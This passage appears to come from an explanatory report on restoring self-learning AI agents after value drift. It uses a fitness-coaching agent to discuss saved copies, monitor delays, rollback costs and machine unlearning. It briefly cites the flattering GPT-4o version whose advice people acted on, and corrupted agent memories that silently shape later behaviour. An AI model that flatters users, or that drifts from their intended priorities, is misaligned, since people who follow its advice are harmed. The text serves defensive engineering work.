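The other parts of the saved copy matter for similar reasons. If the agent's notes still praise long walks, they could change its advice even after the network is restored. Many optimisers keep a running average of recent corrections and continue in that direction. If the average retains 90% of its value at each step, the part left over from before the rollback adds up to nine more steps in the wrong direction. NVIDIA's researchers reset their optimiser whenever they moved the anchor. The saved copy should also include the anchor, because a penalty that still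 refers to the drifted version would pull the restored policy back towards it.

Developers can save all the parts of an agent together and still restore them separately. In Zou and Donz's design, the policy and the memory have separate version histories, so developers can roll back one without the other. A fitness agent could then return to its old policy and still remember that its user has injured a knee. Zou and Donz have not yet shown that the complete design works better than simpler ones.

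### What a rollback cannot restore

Restoring an earlier version of an agent doesn't reverse what has happened since that version was saved. It may be winter now, and the user may have entered a race on the agent's advice, lost months of sleep, or come to enjoy long walks. OpenAI brought back the earlier GPT-4o in about a day, but it couldn't undo any decisions people had made on the flattering version's advice.

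A rollback can cause value drift. If the user's priorities changed along with the reward weights, returning to plan B is 0.14 worse by the user's current standard, and the user didn't choose the change. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) describes a similar dilemma for agents that rewrite their own instructions after a rule changes. Rejecting an update may preserve an obsolete rule, but accepting it may damage abilities the agent still needs. Developers should ask the user before a rollback if they can, unless waiting would be dangerous.

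### How far back the clean copy lies

The longer drift goes unnoticed, the further back developers have to go to find a clean copy. If they save the fitness agent every week, after an alarm they have to go back the whole delay plus an average of half a week to reach a copy saved before the drift began. The table uses the average delays calculated earlier and assumes that the agent learns at a steady rate over half a year.

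| Monitor | Average delay | Average age of newest clean copy | Share of half a year's learning lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep score alone | 6 days | 9.5 days | 5% |
| Total score | 67 days | 70.5 days | 39% |
| Total score, with fewer false alarms | 137 days | 140.5 days | 77% |

Saving the agent more often hardly helps when the delay is long. Daily copies would reduce the loss in the second row from 70.5 days to 67.5. Developers gain much more from a faster alarm, or from keeping old copies for longer, since many delays will exceed the average. At Cursor's pace of one version about every five hours, a delay of 67 days covers some 320 versions, but developers don't need to keep them all. They could keep eight copies, roughly 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 128 days old, though they would sometimes have to go back about twice as far as necessary.

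Developers may also not know which copies the drift has affected. A copy from the end of week 3 still recommends plan B, but its steps weight has already risen to about 0.435, and one more weekly change would put plan A ahead. If developers restored that copy and let the same feedback continue, the advice would switch again within days. They would have to restore the original weights or stop the process that changed them.

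Developers can sometimes recover the lost learning. The fitness agent's rewards are grounded, so developers can restore an old copy and retrain it on the same experience, with the rewards recomputed under the correct weights. However, the records contain little information about plans the agent didn't try.

### Removing only the bad experience

Developers could try to remove only the experience that caused the drift, rather than discard months of learning. Research on machine unlearning, which began largely with requests to delete personal data from trained models, sets a clear standard. If D is all the training data and F is the part to forget, the model should end up like one trained on D without F. The surest method is to retrain the model on D without F. For the fitness agent, that would mean restoring the last copy saved before the bad experience and training it on everything else that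 followed.

The standard is harder to apply to an agent, because its experience depends on its earlier choices. A misleading rating in week 5 might lead the agent to recommend more long walks in week 6 and so collect more ratings of them. Deleting the misleading rating leaves the later ones in place, and nobody has a record of the ratings the agent would have collected without it.

An agent's changes are easiest to remove when they are separate and labelled. In the earlier worked example, one round of feedback raised the steps weight from 0.400 to 0.415. With a log of each adjustment, developers could undo this by subtracting 0.015. They can also delete a note, but they then need to find any later notes based on it. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, warns that a corrupted memory can influence an agent weeks later, with no visible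 sign when it was stored or used. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* recommends recording every update and how it was selected, which would help developers trace a corrupted note's later effects.

*Safe Personal RSI* (2026) applies this idea to an assistant that can change only named blocks of its instructions, while its network stays fixed. When a new version fails a test, the method uses rollback probes to examine the changed instructions and guide the repair. The fitness agent's developers could test its notes similarly by removing a few at a time and checking whether the agent recommends plan B again.

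Changes to a network's weights are much harder to isolate. Approximate unlearning methods avoid full retraining by pushing the network away from the unwanted behaviour. In experiments on language models, a little further training has often brought back what these methods seemed to have removed, even when the new training data didn't contain it. This is a serious weakness for an agent that never stops training, and developers would have to repeat their tests long after the removal.

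Selective removal also requires someone to identify the bad experience. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* reports that failures to retain old abilities were concentrated in a few of the agents' paths of development, which is somewhat encouraging. A misleading rating that taught a customer-service agent to give unreasonable refunds would be a good candidate for removal. But the fitness agent's reward weights moved in many small steps. If each step came from honest ratings of pleasant walks, developers would find no bad rating to remove, even if the user never meant to give up sleep.
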